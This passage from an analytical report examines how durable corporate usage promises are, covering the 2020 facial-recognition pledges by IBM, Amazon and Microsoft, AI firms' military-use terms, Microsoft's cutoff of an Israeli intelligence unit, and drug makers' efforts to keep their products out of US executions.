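Exact wording still gave outsiders advance warning. Google deleted its list almost fifteen months before the classified contract, and OpenAI removed its ban eleven months before the partnership with Anduril. Employees, investors and legislators who read the deletions as a sign of what was coming had a chance to act first. Outsiders had no such warning about Nimbus, whose special terms were reported in the press more than three years after the contract was signed.

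Publishing the exact contract language also made it easier to improve. Because OpenAI published its first surveillance clause, critics could point out that it left a gap for purchased data, and within days the company had a better clause. Google's terms became public through a leak, and no comparable amendment is known. But the two cases differ in other ways. OpenAI signed at the height of the dispute over Anthropic and sells to millions of consumers who could cancel, while Google signed two months later, after several competitors had accepted similar terms.

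Eight texts from three companies are too few to isolate the effect of wording, especially since a company that hopes for military business has reason to write vaguely from the start. Where the promise was written may have mattered more. Google's list and OpenAI's ban were on web pages that the companies could edit on their own, before any customer made a public demand. Anthropic's limits were in the terms the Pentagon was working under, so the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them, and Anthropic had to answer.

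## How long public attention lasts: facial recognition and cloud services

Google and OpenAI could easily delete their promises because few people protest against a revised web page. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their promises under much closer public attention, in June 2020, during the protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd on May 25. All three companies limited their sales of facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of faces. They made these promises within four days of each other, so public attention was about equally high for each, and later differences between the promises probably have other causes. The attention did not last. Pew Research Center found that support for the Black Lives Matter movement fell from 67 percent of American adults in June 2020 to 55 percent that September.

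### Three promises in four days

In a June 8 letter to five members of Congress, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and would not condone anyone's use of such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (IBM, 2020). The letter did not define "general purpose". ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* adds, citing Axios, that IBM would keep supporting existing clients.

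Amazon followed on June 10. Two years earlier, the ACLU had revealed that the company was selling its facial recognition tool, Rekognition, to police, and it had led a coalition against the sales since then (ACLU 2020). Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* gave Congress a year to write rules and exempted groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children. It was two paragraphs long and did not explain how the pause would work. Six days later, Congressman Gomez (2020) asked about this in *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos* and complained that Amazon had largely ignored the questions he had been sending for nearly two years.

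On June 11, 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". Microsoft was not supplying the software to any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police without new regulations* (2020).

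Microsoft therefore gave up no existing sales, and Amazon gave up very little. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid about $7 a month for its searches. The United States also has some 18,000 police agencies, none a large enough customer to hurt Amazon or Microsoft. A national government is a different kind of buyer, and two of the three promises later faced pressure from one.

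### IBM and the UK Home Office

Within about two months of its letter, IBM took on police work close to the limits of its promise. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* describes a contract with Britain's interior ministry for a platform on which police could search their databases. The searches would use the Police National Database's biometric algorithm, so IBM was not selling its own facial recognition. The deal came too soon after the letter for fading attention to explain it.

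That September, IBM called for US export controls on facial recognition. It singled out "one-to-many" systems, which compare one face with a whole database, as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. In 2023 it agreed to supply such a system to the UK Home Office under a £54.7 million contract, which Wilding revealed in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. Immigration officials and police will use the platform to match photos against stored images. According to the government's notice on Find a Tender, the UK procurement site, the work starts with fingerprints. A later stage adds a face-matching algorithm for immigration and prepares for facial matching by police.

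IBM's spokesman told Wilding that the contract was consistent with the 2020 commitment. He said the platform can't take in video, which it would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd. His claim fits the commitment's literal wording, since a system built for one ministry is arguably not a general-purpose product. But IBM had warned against one-to-many matching, and few readers in 2020 would have expected the company to supply it to police three years later. IBM had narrowed the promise by reinterpreting "general purpose". By then, Krishna's letter had disappeared from IBM's website, apparently in early 2022, according to TechSpot, though nothing connects its removal to the contract.

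Reporters found the contract within about a month of its signing, and IBM defended it. In the model's terms, the chance that outsiders notice (d) was high, but the harm to IBM's business and reputation (A) seems to have been small. A small fall in the penalty for an exposed breach can change a company's decision, as the first case in the earlier table shows. Refusing the customer costs 32 there, and d is 0.9, so the company keeps its promise only while the penalty stays above 35.6. The penalty starts at 50. If public anger halves every year, the company has a reason to give in after about six months, even if reporters watch as closely as before.

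### Amazon and the FBI

Amazon's pause was due to end in June 2021. That May the company removed the time limit, as Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* reported, although Congress had passed no law and did not seem close to passing one. Amazon declined to explain the decision. The extension is only weak evidence that promises can outlast public attention, because a jury had convicted Floyd's killer just four weeks earlier and the subject was back in the news.

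In 2020 Amazon announced a pause on "police use" of its facial recognition technology. The moratorium is still in the service terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, updated in May 2026, but it is narrower than the announcement suggested. It covers only police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and police may still use the feature to find missing persons.

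In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon Rekognition. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reports that neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI had access to facial recognition, which is only one of the tool's functions. Computer Weekly identified the work as "Project Tyr". According to Biometric Update's *Amazon firm*, Amazon executives reportedly defended the project by saying that they had only ever withdrawn accounts used for criminal investigations, a defense that fits poorly with the FBI's role as a criminal investigator.

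The AWS terms include a moratorium on police departments' use of face comparison, but another clause sets conditions for "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use it in criminal investigations. For instance, a trained person must make any decision that affects someone's civil liberties, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the system. AWS gives an FBI statement as an example of such a disclosure. The simplest way to reconcile this clause with the moratorium is that AWS does not count the FBI as a police department, although the conditions may also be there for when the moratorium ends.

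Amazon did not say in 2020 whether its moratorium on police use of Rekognition applied only to American police. The Financial Times later reported that UK forces had kept using Rekognition after the announcement. Charles Forrest, a former AWS account manager who is suing the company over his dismissal, makes broader claims about British police, based on documents nobody has verified. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* includes Amazon's denial that it broke the moratorium. Amazon had first stressed that its self-imposed moratorium was not a legal obligation.

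### Microsoft's condition

Microsoft has kept its promise in force and added to it. In September 2026, its licensing terms still barred customers from using Azure facial recognition "by or for" a US police department, so a contractor couldn't use it on a department's behalf. The company can suspend a violator immediately. In 2022 it also began requiring new customers to apply for access (Microsoft, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*), which lets it turn buyers away before they start using the service.

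In May 2024 Microsoft extended the police ban to Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that police anywhere in the world are also barred from using the service for real-time facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras. The same article mentions that Microsoft refused a California police department's request for this capability. Smith had described a similar refusal in April 2019, so the request probably came before the promise and did not test it.

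Microsoft's promise about police departments ends when a suitable national law exists, and Congress has not passed one. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would require explicit congressional authorization for federal biometric systems. If it passed, Microsoft would have to decide whether a law about federal systems satisfied its promise. Until then, Microsoft can keep its promise by doing nothing, whereas Amazon had to act to stop its own from expiring.

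| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What the wording left open | Latest known position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | No general-purpose facial recognition | Systems built for one client | Contracted in 2023 to supply face matching to the UK government | Narrowed |
| Amazon | No police use for one year | Which agencies count as police | No time limit, but limited to police departments' criminal investigations | Narrowed in scope, extended in time |
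| Microsoft | No sales to US police until a national law exists | Federal agencies and foreign police | In its terms and extended to another service | Largely untested |

The two promises still in force are in contract terms that every customer accepts and any reporter can check, while IBM's was in a letter. Even if few people read the terms, one who finds a violation can revive public interest. Staff can also apply them after the executives who made the promise have moved on. But neither Amazon nor Microsoft is known to have turned down a large government contract because of these terms, so this is weaker evidence than Anthropic's refusal.

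### Axon and its ethics board

Axon had more to lose, because police are its main customers. It makes Tasers and is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts, which concluded in June 2019 that facial recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell face matching on its cameras "at this time", which left it free to reverse the decision without meeting any conditions.

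The board could only advise Axon. In June 2022, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. The board had recently voted against even a limited police trial of such drones, and nine of its members resigned over the announcement. Their departure had some effect, since Axon paused the project, but it also removed most of the people whose advice had led to the decision on facial recognition.

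In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had served on Axon's ethics board, told the Associated Press that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

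Better technology is a legitimate reason to reconsider, since Axon based its 2019 decision largely on accuracy and facial recognition had improved a good deal by 2025. But Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and the angle of the face still affect accuracy, and can affect it more for people with darker skin. Competition explains less, since Motorola Solutions, a rival in body cameras, said it could add facial recognition but had chosen not to use it to identify people proactively. Fading public attention may have made it easier for Axon to reconsider, though a police trial on public streets was bound to attract some. The loss of the board probably mattered more, because its members had followed the subject when few others did and could embarrass Axon by leaving.

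### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Public attention can also make a company enforce its existing terms. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. In May the company had said that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used software on their own systems.

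After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. The review found evidence supporting parts of the report, such as the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands by Israel's defense ministry. On September 25 Brad Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain services to a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft examined its own business records and did not read the customer's data. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's reporting had helped.

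Microsoft kept supplying cybersecurity services to Israel and kept its wider business with the Israeli military. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data center soon after the August story and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision therefore enforced the rule but may not have ended the surveillance. Elbit's cancelled shell similarly went to another manufacturer.

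Employees had been protesting against Microsoft's Israeli contracts for more than a year, and the company fired several of them. The protests kept the subject in the news, but Microsoft cut off the services only after journalists had produced specific evidence of what one unit stored and where. Its lawyers could check that evidence against the company's terms, whereas Microsoft could answer a general complaint about military work by saying that it had found no violation.

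### How customers and staff reacted in 2026

The public reacted quickly to OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. The research firm Sensor Tower, whose figures TechCrunch published, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on February 28 from the day before. The Pentagon had broken with Anthropic on February 27. US downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 37 percent that day and another 51 percent the next, and the app became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

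The underlying change was probably less dramatic than these percentages suggest, because few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day, and a nearly fourfold rise can still be a small share of ChatGPT's users. Uninstalling the app does not cancel a subscription, and some people may have reinstalled it. The daily figures show that customers noticed and reacted, but not that OpenAI lost much revenue.

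More than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits by the day of the Pentagon's deadline. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned in early March, objecting that the company had not deliberated enough about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, then supported Anthropic in a court brief.

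The pressure lasted long enough to improve OpenAI's contract on March 2, but it did not stop Google from accepting weaker wording in April. Google's staff were still objecting, but its customers had less reason to leave because rivals had already accepted similar terms.

### Whether people punish a broken promise

Experiments can separate anger at a broken promise from anger at the act itself. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, showed participants a company whose conduct contradicted its statements about social responsibility. Participants judged the company more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after. When the statement came first, they reacted less strongly if it was abstract. This supports the model's assumption that breaking a vague promise does a company less harm, and it suggests that a company puts its reputation at risk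 when it promises something specific.

The experiment measured attitudes, however, and people who call a company hypocritical may still buy from it. Sales data are less encouraging. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) studied Goya, an American food brand whose chief executive praised President Trump in July 2020. Opponents called for a boycott and supporters urged people to buy more. Goya's sales rose by 22 percent, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Goya had not broken a promise, so the case shows only that a political controversy's effect on purchases can be brief and that a company's supporters may outspend its critics.

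Neither study covers employees, whose reaction may last longer. An engineer who resigns usually stays away, whereas a shopper can easily switch brands and switch back. The staff protests at Google in 2018 and 2026 had different results, which suggests that threats to resign work only while managers believe that people will leave.

### When attention provokes the customer

Publicity can also make the customer angrier, as Judge Lin found it had at the Pentagon. On this view, Anthropic would have done better to negotiate quietly. The model gives some idea of the trade-off. If publicity adds 30 to the penalty for breaking the promise in the first case, the expected penalty rises by 27. Extra punishment from the customer above about 34 cancels that gain, and a national government can easily impose more.

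But negotiating quietly would have left Anthropic with fewer allies, and the Pentagon could have obtained a concession that outsiders never heard about. If the D.C. Circuit was right that the refusal itself led to the punishment, keeping quiet would not have protected the company.

The risk also depends on who creates the attention. Krishna, Smith and Amazon's managers criticized no particular buyer in 2020, and no police department could have retaliated effectively. In 2025 journalists made the accusation against Unit 8200, and Microsoft described its response as applying its standard terms. Anthropic's chief executive argued his case himself, against a named official, while that official was deciding what to do. A company can gain much of the protection of publicity by publishing its limits before any customer objects and leaving outsiders to report violations. A hostile buyer then has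 less reason to treat the limits as a personal attack.

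## Control after the sale: drugs used in executions

Microsoft could cut off an Israeli intelligence unit because it runs the cloud service the unit was using. Drug companies have no such control once a vial leaves the warehouse. Wholesalers, hospitals and pharmacies then decide where it goes, and a prison needs only a few vials for an execution. In 2011, drug makers began trying to keep their products out of executions in the United States, and their commitments have survived even though state governments have spent years trying to get around them.

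### How the makers came to refuse

Until about 2009, nearly all American lethal injections used the same three drugs. Sodium thiopental made the prisoner unconscious, a second drug paralyzed the muscles, and a third stopped the heart. Anchorage Daily News' *Pfizer blocks the use of its drugs in executions* traces the later shortages to 2009, when the only federally approved thiopental factory closed because of production problems, not because of campaigners.

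Hospira, the American maker of thiopental, planned to move production to its plant in Liscate, Italy. The Italian parliament would allow this only if Hospira kept the drug out of executions, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Hospira kills production of death-row drug, Pentothal* (2011). Hospira had never approved of that use, but it sold through wholesalers. *Lack of lethal injection drug means Florida must develop new execution procedure* quotes Hospira's statement that Italy wanted it to control the product "all the way to the ultimate end user", which Hospira concluded it could not do. Fierce Pharma's *Thiopental shortage to linger with Hospira's exit* reports that the company also feared the Italian authorities would hold it liable for any thiopental that reached a prison. Hospira gave up the drug in January 2011.

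Hospira acted under a legal threat, so its exit is weak evidence of whether it would have kept a voluntary promise. But it shows that a company can sincerely oppose a use of its product and still be unable to prevent it.

Several states switched to pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold as Nembutal for conditions including severe epilepsy. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Lundbeck first wrote to governors and prison departments in 16 states asking them not to use the drug for executions, and they ignored the request. Lundbeck could not simply stop selling Nembutal to prisons, because it had never sold the drug to them directly.

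In the summer of 2011, Lundbeck changed how it sold Nembutal. Hands Off Cain's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011) reproduces the announcement. Lundbeck would review every order and refuse those from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. A specialty pharmacy would then ship the approved orders straight to the buyers, who had to sign a form promising not to pass the drug on without Lundbeck's written permission. Drugmakers already used direct shipping of this kind, called drop shipping, for about 9 percent of their products, mostly costly drugs or ones in low demand, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World.

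European governments supported the refusals. Germany's health minister asked the drug industry to block exports of thiopental for American executions, and the industry agreed, the journalist Ned Stafford reported. In December 2011 the European Commission extended its regulation on goods used for capital punishment and torture to cover drugs for lethal injection, according to Worthington, Finlay and Regnard (2022), in *Efficacy and safety of drugs used for ‘assisted dying’*. Companies have since needed official permission to export drugs such as pentobarbital from the European Union, so part of what European makers had promised voluntarily became law.

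That same month Lundbeck agreed to sell Nembutal to Akorn, an American company. Lundbeck wrote its restrictions into the contract of sale, which is on file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so they did not lapse with the sale. Some of the landmine promises had lost their force when the companies that made them changed owners. Akorn could sell Nembutal only under Lundbeck's distribution plan, but that duty would end when the first generic version came on the market. The contract also gives outsiders no rights, so a campaign group could not have enforced it. In 2016 Akorn was still trying to keep the drug out of executions.

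### Pfizer's controls, step by step

Hospira had restricted seven other products that states used or were considering for executions. It and its distributors stopped selling them directly to prison hospitals, but prisons could still buy them from resellers further down the supply chain. Ohio reportedly used Hospira drugs in January 2014 to execute Dennis McGuire, who gasped and convulsed. His family sued the company. In June 2015 Arkansas bought potassium chloride with a Hospira label.

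Pfizer bought Hospira in September 2015 and at first kept the same system. The New York State pension fund, a large shareholder, considered it badly flawed and argued, in letters exchanged with Pfizer and the SEC, that other makers of the same drugs had stricter controls that worked. On March 1, 2016, the SEC's staff let Pfizer keep the fund's proposal off the shareholder ballot. Pfizer's new, much stricter policy is dated March 28, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Pfizer Takes Strong Position Against the Use of Its Meds*. The company announced it on May 13.

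GBH's *Pfizer to stop selling drugs for use in lethal injections* (2016) quotes most of the terms. Each term blocks one way for prisons to get the drugs but has a loophole.

| Control | What Pfizer requires | How a drug could still reach a prison |
|---|---|---|
| Named products | Restrictions on seven drugs, increased to 13 by November 2017 | The state switches to a drug that is not on the list |
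| Selected sellers | Only chosen wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers receive the drugs | The state already has stock |
| No resale to prisons | Sellers must accept this condition to be supplied | A seller makes a mistake, or the buyer hides its purpose |
| Certificates from government buyers | The drugs are for the buyer's own use in patient care, not for "any penal purposes" | The buyer signs a false certificate |
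| Monitoring | Pfizer watches distribution and acts on violations | The state keeps its supplier secret |

Pfizer had to add products to its list because states kept changing the drugs they used. In November 2017 Nebraska announced that it would use diazepam, fentanyl, cisatracurium and potassium chloride in an execution. Of these four, only potassium chloride had been on Pfizer's list in 2016. Pfizer had since added six drugs, including diazepam and fentanyl, but not cisatracurium, according to the list in Outsourcing-Pharma.

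Limiting the number of sellers matters because a single lapse can supply several executions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 resellers each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of letting a box of the drug go to a prison. The chance that at least one does is 63 percent. With 50 resellers, it is 5 percent. But Pfizer can't shorten the list of hospitals this way, because their patients need the drugs.

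Pfizer promised to restrict and monitor its sales. It did not guarantee that its drugs would never be used to kill a prisoner, and Lundbeck had likewise said that it could not give guarantees. Pfizer therefore keeps its promise even if a vial is stolen or resold, as long as it followed its own procedures and tries to get the vial back. Motorola's promise to do "everything reasonably possible" about landmines was limited in the same way, but Pfizer named the steps it would take, so an outsider can check whether it took them.

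### How states got around the controls

Some states tried foreign suppliers. Arizona bought drugs from a British company, Dream Pharma, before Britain restricted exports. In the fall of 2015, federal officials at airports seized thiopental that Texas and Arizona had ordered from an unapproved source in India. Other states used straw buyers, who buy a product for someone else without disclosing that they are doing so.

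Compounding pharmacies, which prepare drugs to order for patients whose needs the standard products don't meet, were a more dependable source. They operate without the FDA's normal oversight. By 2016 Georgia, Missouri and Texas had obtained pentobarbital from them. A manufacturer's contracts with its wholesalers can't stop a pharmacy from making its own version of a drug. The pharmacies' professional association opposes taking part in executions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pfizer Announces Restrictions to Keep States From Using Its Medicines in Executions*, but a state needs only one pharmacy willing to supply it.

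Secrecy laws make it easier for such a pharmacy to agree to supply execution drugs. By 2016 most of the 32 states with the death penalty were hiding their drug sources, arguing that suppliers would otherwise face harassment or violence. Robert Dunham, who then ran the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group, thought the real purpose was "to keep the manufacturers in the dark" about misuse of their products. Whatever the motive, secrecy protects willing suppliers and hides them from manufacturers that are trying to monitor their sales. In the model's terms, it brings d, the chance that outsiders notice, close to zero for anyone who secretly supplies a prison.

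Blau (2026), in *This State Is Spending More on Lethal Injections*, sued Georgia for its records and found that it had paid more than $1.1 million since the start of the pandemic to at least one contractor for work on lethal injections. Georgia carried out one execution in that time. The state's spending had also risen substantially since before 2017. Part of the money pays for medical staff, so the spending doesn't measure what the drug makers' refusal cost Georgia, but it suggests that willing suppliers and doctors can charge a great deal.

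Some states chose methods that need no drugs. Louisiana had gone 15 years without an execution because it could not get the drugs, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*, and resumed in 2025 with nitrogen gas. South Carolina resumed lethal injections in September 2024, after a gap of about 13 years, but used a firing squad to execute Brad Sigmon in 2025. Idaho made the firing squad its main method in July 2026, after spending almost $1 million on a new execution chamber.

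### The gas suppliers' refusal

Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen in January 2024, making the prisoner breathe the gas through a mask until he died from lack of oxygen. Three large American suppliers, Airgas, Air Products and Matheson, have said they will not provide nitrogen for executions. Like the drug makers, they sell hardly any of their product to prisons and find the association embarrassing.

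The gas companies have much less control. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, many firms separate and bottle it, and factories use it for work such as welding and food packaging. Buyers don't need a prescription, and distributors have little reason to ask what the gas is for. Alabama continued to execute prisoners with nitrogen after the three companies refused to supply it for that purpose.

A court did more to restrict nitrogen executions. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Alabama's procedure was unconstitutionally cruel and barred the state from using it on Jeffery Lee. *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026) reports that Alabama appealed but also said it would execute Lee by lethal injection instead. Alabama executed him in September.

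### Lawsuits to recover the drugs

In April 2017 Arkansas planned to execute eight prisoners in eleven days, before its supply of one drug expired. The state had also bought ten boxes of vecuronium bromide, a paralyzing drug on Pfizer's restricted list, from McKesson, the largest American drug wholesaler. McKesson claimed that the state had misled it about the drug's purpose and that the state had kept the boxes after agreeing to return them and receiving a full refund. YubaNet (2017) described McKesson's lawsuit as the first that any private company had brought directly to stop the use of medicines in executions.

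McKesson twice persuaded a county judge to block the use of the drug. It withdrew its first lawsuit when a federal judge halted all the executions for other reasons, and sued again when an appeals court lifted that halt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices clear stops on lethal drug* (2017). The second order came on April 19, and the Arkansas Supreme Court suspended it the next day. McKesson (2017) announced that it had "done all we can do at this time to recover our product". Arkansas executed four of the eight men that month.

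McKesson kept pursuing its claim, and in July the state was appealing a judge's refusal to dismiss the case, according to UALR Public Radio's *Arkansas Appealing Judge's Ruling On Execution Drug Lawsuit* (2017). By then, winning could not have kept McKesson's product out of that April's executions. Courthouse News reported that the company had told the court that using the drug would damage its reputation. A refund or damages would not have repaired that harm.

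The drug maker Alvogen had more success in Nevada, where it sued in July 2018 to stop the state from using its sedative midazolam to execute Scott Dozier. Alvogen said Nevada had obtained the drug by deception. A judge blocked the drug's use hours before the scheduled execution. Nevada never executed Dozier, who died in prison in January 2019.

Both companies made much the same argument, that the state had obtained the drug by hiding its purpose, but in Arkansas a higher court intervened in time to let the executions go ahead. Even a seller with a good contract can still depend on how quickly judges act against their own state government. The lawsuits are still strong evidence that the companies meant what they promised, because a company that only wanted to look principled could have issued a press release and left the state with the drug.

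### Why the makers did not give in

Prisons bought so little that M, the profit at stake in selling to them, was tiny. Nembutal accounted for less than 1 percent of Lundbeck's worldwide sales, including sales to hospitals. Lundbeck sold the drug and two other products to Akorn for at most $60 million, according to The Pharma Letter's *Lundbeck divests three branded injectables to Akorn* (2011). The small profit made it easy for the drug makers to refuse prisons but does not explain why they all did. M was also tiny for most of the 47 companies linked to landmines, and 30 of the 47 would not make a promise.

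The Pentagon bought many other things from the mine companies. States also buy far more medicine than executions require, for public hospitals and for patients with state health insurance, so they could have threatened to stop those purchases. No state is known to have done so. Stopping them would have hurt the states' own patients, and the makers were hard to replace. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, warned in 2019 that drug companies might stop selling medicines to the state if it used their products for executions.

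Using the drugs in executions also contradicted their purpose. Doctors, who decide which drugs their patients get, belong to a profession that rejects taking part in executions. Thomas DiNapoli, who oversees New York's pension fund, said that "a company in the business of healing people" risks its reputation by supplying drugs for executions. A chip maker whose part turns up in a landmine faces some of the same embarrassment, but its main customers don't buy chips to save lives. McGuire's family had also shown that a maker whose drugs were used in executions might end up in court, so supplying prisons carried a risk of legal liability.

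General public attention probably mattered less. In January 2016 Pfizer told the SEC that the use of medicines in executions had not been a "consistent or sustained topic of widespread public debate", though it had an interest in saying so because it wanted to exclude the pension fund's proposal. Even so, the people who followed the subject closely were mainly campaigners, doctors, lawyers and some investors, who, unlike the crowds of June 2020, were still following it years later.

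European law drove Hospira out of thiopental and made it harder for European companies to change their minds. It explains less about Pfizer, an American company that could have supplied American prisons from American factories. Investors seem to have had more influence on Pfizer. The New York fund had persuaded two other companies to impose controls by threatening shareholder proposals, and The Hindu reported that Lundbeck had come under "enormous pressure from campaign groups and investors". Pfizer adopted its stricter policy four weeks after winning the right to ignore the fund's proposal. It may already have been preparing the policy, but the policy closed the gap the fund had complained about.

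Companies imposed their restrictions one at a time over five years and became nearly unanimous only at the end, so unanimity can't explain why the early ones acted, though it helps explain why none is known to have gone back to supplying prisons. When Dyer counted 25 approved makers, all opposed, any company that resumed sales would have been the only one. It would have drawn all the criticism and earned revenue from only a few boxes.

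Drug makers therefore seem to have kept their commitments mainly because they had little to lose by refusing and because executions conflict with the purpose of medicine. It also helped that the states could not retaliate. European law and investors did more than these factors to turn the makers' objections into controls that worked. Hospira, for example, had objected to executions for years while its drugs kept reaching prisons.

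### A promise that survived and executions that continued

Pfizer kept its promise by the definitions used here, which do not depend on whether the promise reduced the number of executions. It tightened its controls after states got around the earlier ones, and later extended them to more drugs.

| Years | US executions in each year | What happened to the supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | 52, 46 | Thiopental production stops |
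| 2011–2015 | 43, 43, 39, 35, 28 | Lundbeck and others restrict sales; Europe limits exports |
| 2016–2020 | 20, 23, 25, 22, 17 | All approved makers oppose the use |
| 2021–2024 | 11, 18, 24, 25 | Alabama begins using nitrogen; South Carolina resumes lethal injections |
| 2025–2026 | 47, and 40 by December 3 | Louisiana resumes executions with nitrogen |

Executions fell by almost half between 2009 and 2015, as the restrictions spread, but they had already fallen from 98 in 1999 to 52 in 2009. Much of the decline therefore had other causes, including fewer death sentences. When Pfizer announced its policy, WHYY's *Pfizer says it’s blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* predicted little effect on executions, because states were already struggling to find drugs or abolishing the death penalty.

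The 47 executions in 2025 were the most since 2009, according to Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). No drug maker is known to have changed its policy that year. Florida carried out 19 of the 47. It carried out another 21 by early December 2026, more than half of the executions listed for that year in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Executions and Stays 2026* (2026). The number of executions now depends mostly on how determined a few state governments are.

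The restrictions have had a clearer effect where officials were less determined or had no other method ready. South Carolina and Louisiana each went more than a decade without an execution. In Ohio, DeWine has postponed every execution scheduled during his time in office, including eight set for 2026, citing the drug makers' unwillingness to supply the state. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* claims that the controls led a number of states to stop executing prisoners. Reprieve campaigned for those controls, but what happened in these three states supports a limited version of its claim.

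Critics argue that the refusals did harm. David Muhlhausen of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused Pfizer of giving in to special interests and said that the death penalty deters crime. Critics also argue that the shortage made executions crueler by pushing states toward untested combinations of drugs. Arizona first used one in 2014 to execute Joseph Wood, who received 15 doses and took about two hours to die. The makers can answer that the state chose to use an experimental method and could have waited. But a company that refuses in order to prevent suffering should consider what the customer will do instead, and in this case the replacement was sometimes worse.

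The restrictions also affected people outside prisons. Pentobarbital has been unavailable for assisted dying in Oregon since 2015, partly because of the European export rule, according to Worthington and colleagues. Doctors turned to mixtures of other drugs, and the median time from swallowing them to death has doubled.

Nobody outside the state governments knows exactly where states now get their execution drugs. Many states use pentobarbital, and in 2026 the federal government reauthorized it for executions. That November, Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit although his lawyers and a group of state lawmakers had sought a delay over concerns about the drug's supplier, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026).

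The most important unknown is where Florida, the state that executes the most people, gets its drugs. In 2017 it adopted a combination of etomidate, rocuronium bromide and potassium acetate, all of which are on Pfizer's restricted list. Several companies make these drugs, so Florida's supply may not have come from Pfizer, and the state keeps the name of its supplier secret. If the drugs come from licensed manufacturers, at least one company's distribution controls have been failing.

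## Joint and time-limited promises: vaccines, drug prices and armed robots

The makers of execution drugs became nearly unanimous one company at a time, over five years. Nine COVID-19 vaccine developers made a joint promise on one day in September 2020, while the US government was buying their vaccines and pressing for speed. Six robot makers made a joint promise in 2022. Acting together can strengthen a promise because it changes what a refusal achieves.

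### Why it matters whether every supplier refuses

If every supplier refuses to support a practice, the refusal may prevent it, because the buyer has no other supplier to use. When only one refuses, the buyer can go to another, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic refused its terms.

The model of a firm's decision can show this if V, the value that leaders place on the principle, has two parts. Let v be what they would give up to stay out of the practice themselves, and g what they would give up to prevent it altogether. They get g only if every other supplier also refuses, which has probability π. Leaving aside punishment and reputation, the company refuses if

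v + πg > M

Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 10, g is 50 and the profit M is 32. The company refuses if it thinks the chance π that all the others will refuse is above 44 percent. A joint promise helps by raising π. But joint refusals can collapse quickly, because one known defection reduces π to zero, and each remaining company is then giving up 32 for something it values at 10.

Joint promises are also harder to sustain in large groups. If each of the other suppliers independently has a 95 percent chance of holding firm, the chance that all the others do is 77 percent in a group of six, 66 percent in a group of nine and 29 percent in a group of 25. A company with the numbers above would refuse in the two smaller groups but comply in the largest. The 25 makers of potential execution drugs probably held firm because M was tiny, so most of them would have refused whatever the others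 did.

When all the other companies refuse to sell, the reward for breaking the promise also rises, because a desperate buyer will pay a lot to the only willing seller. If M for a lone defector rises to 100, this company sells even when it is certain that all the others will refuse.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

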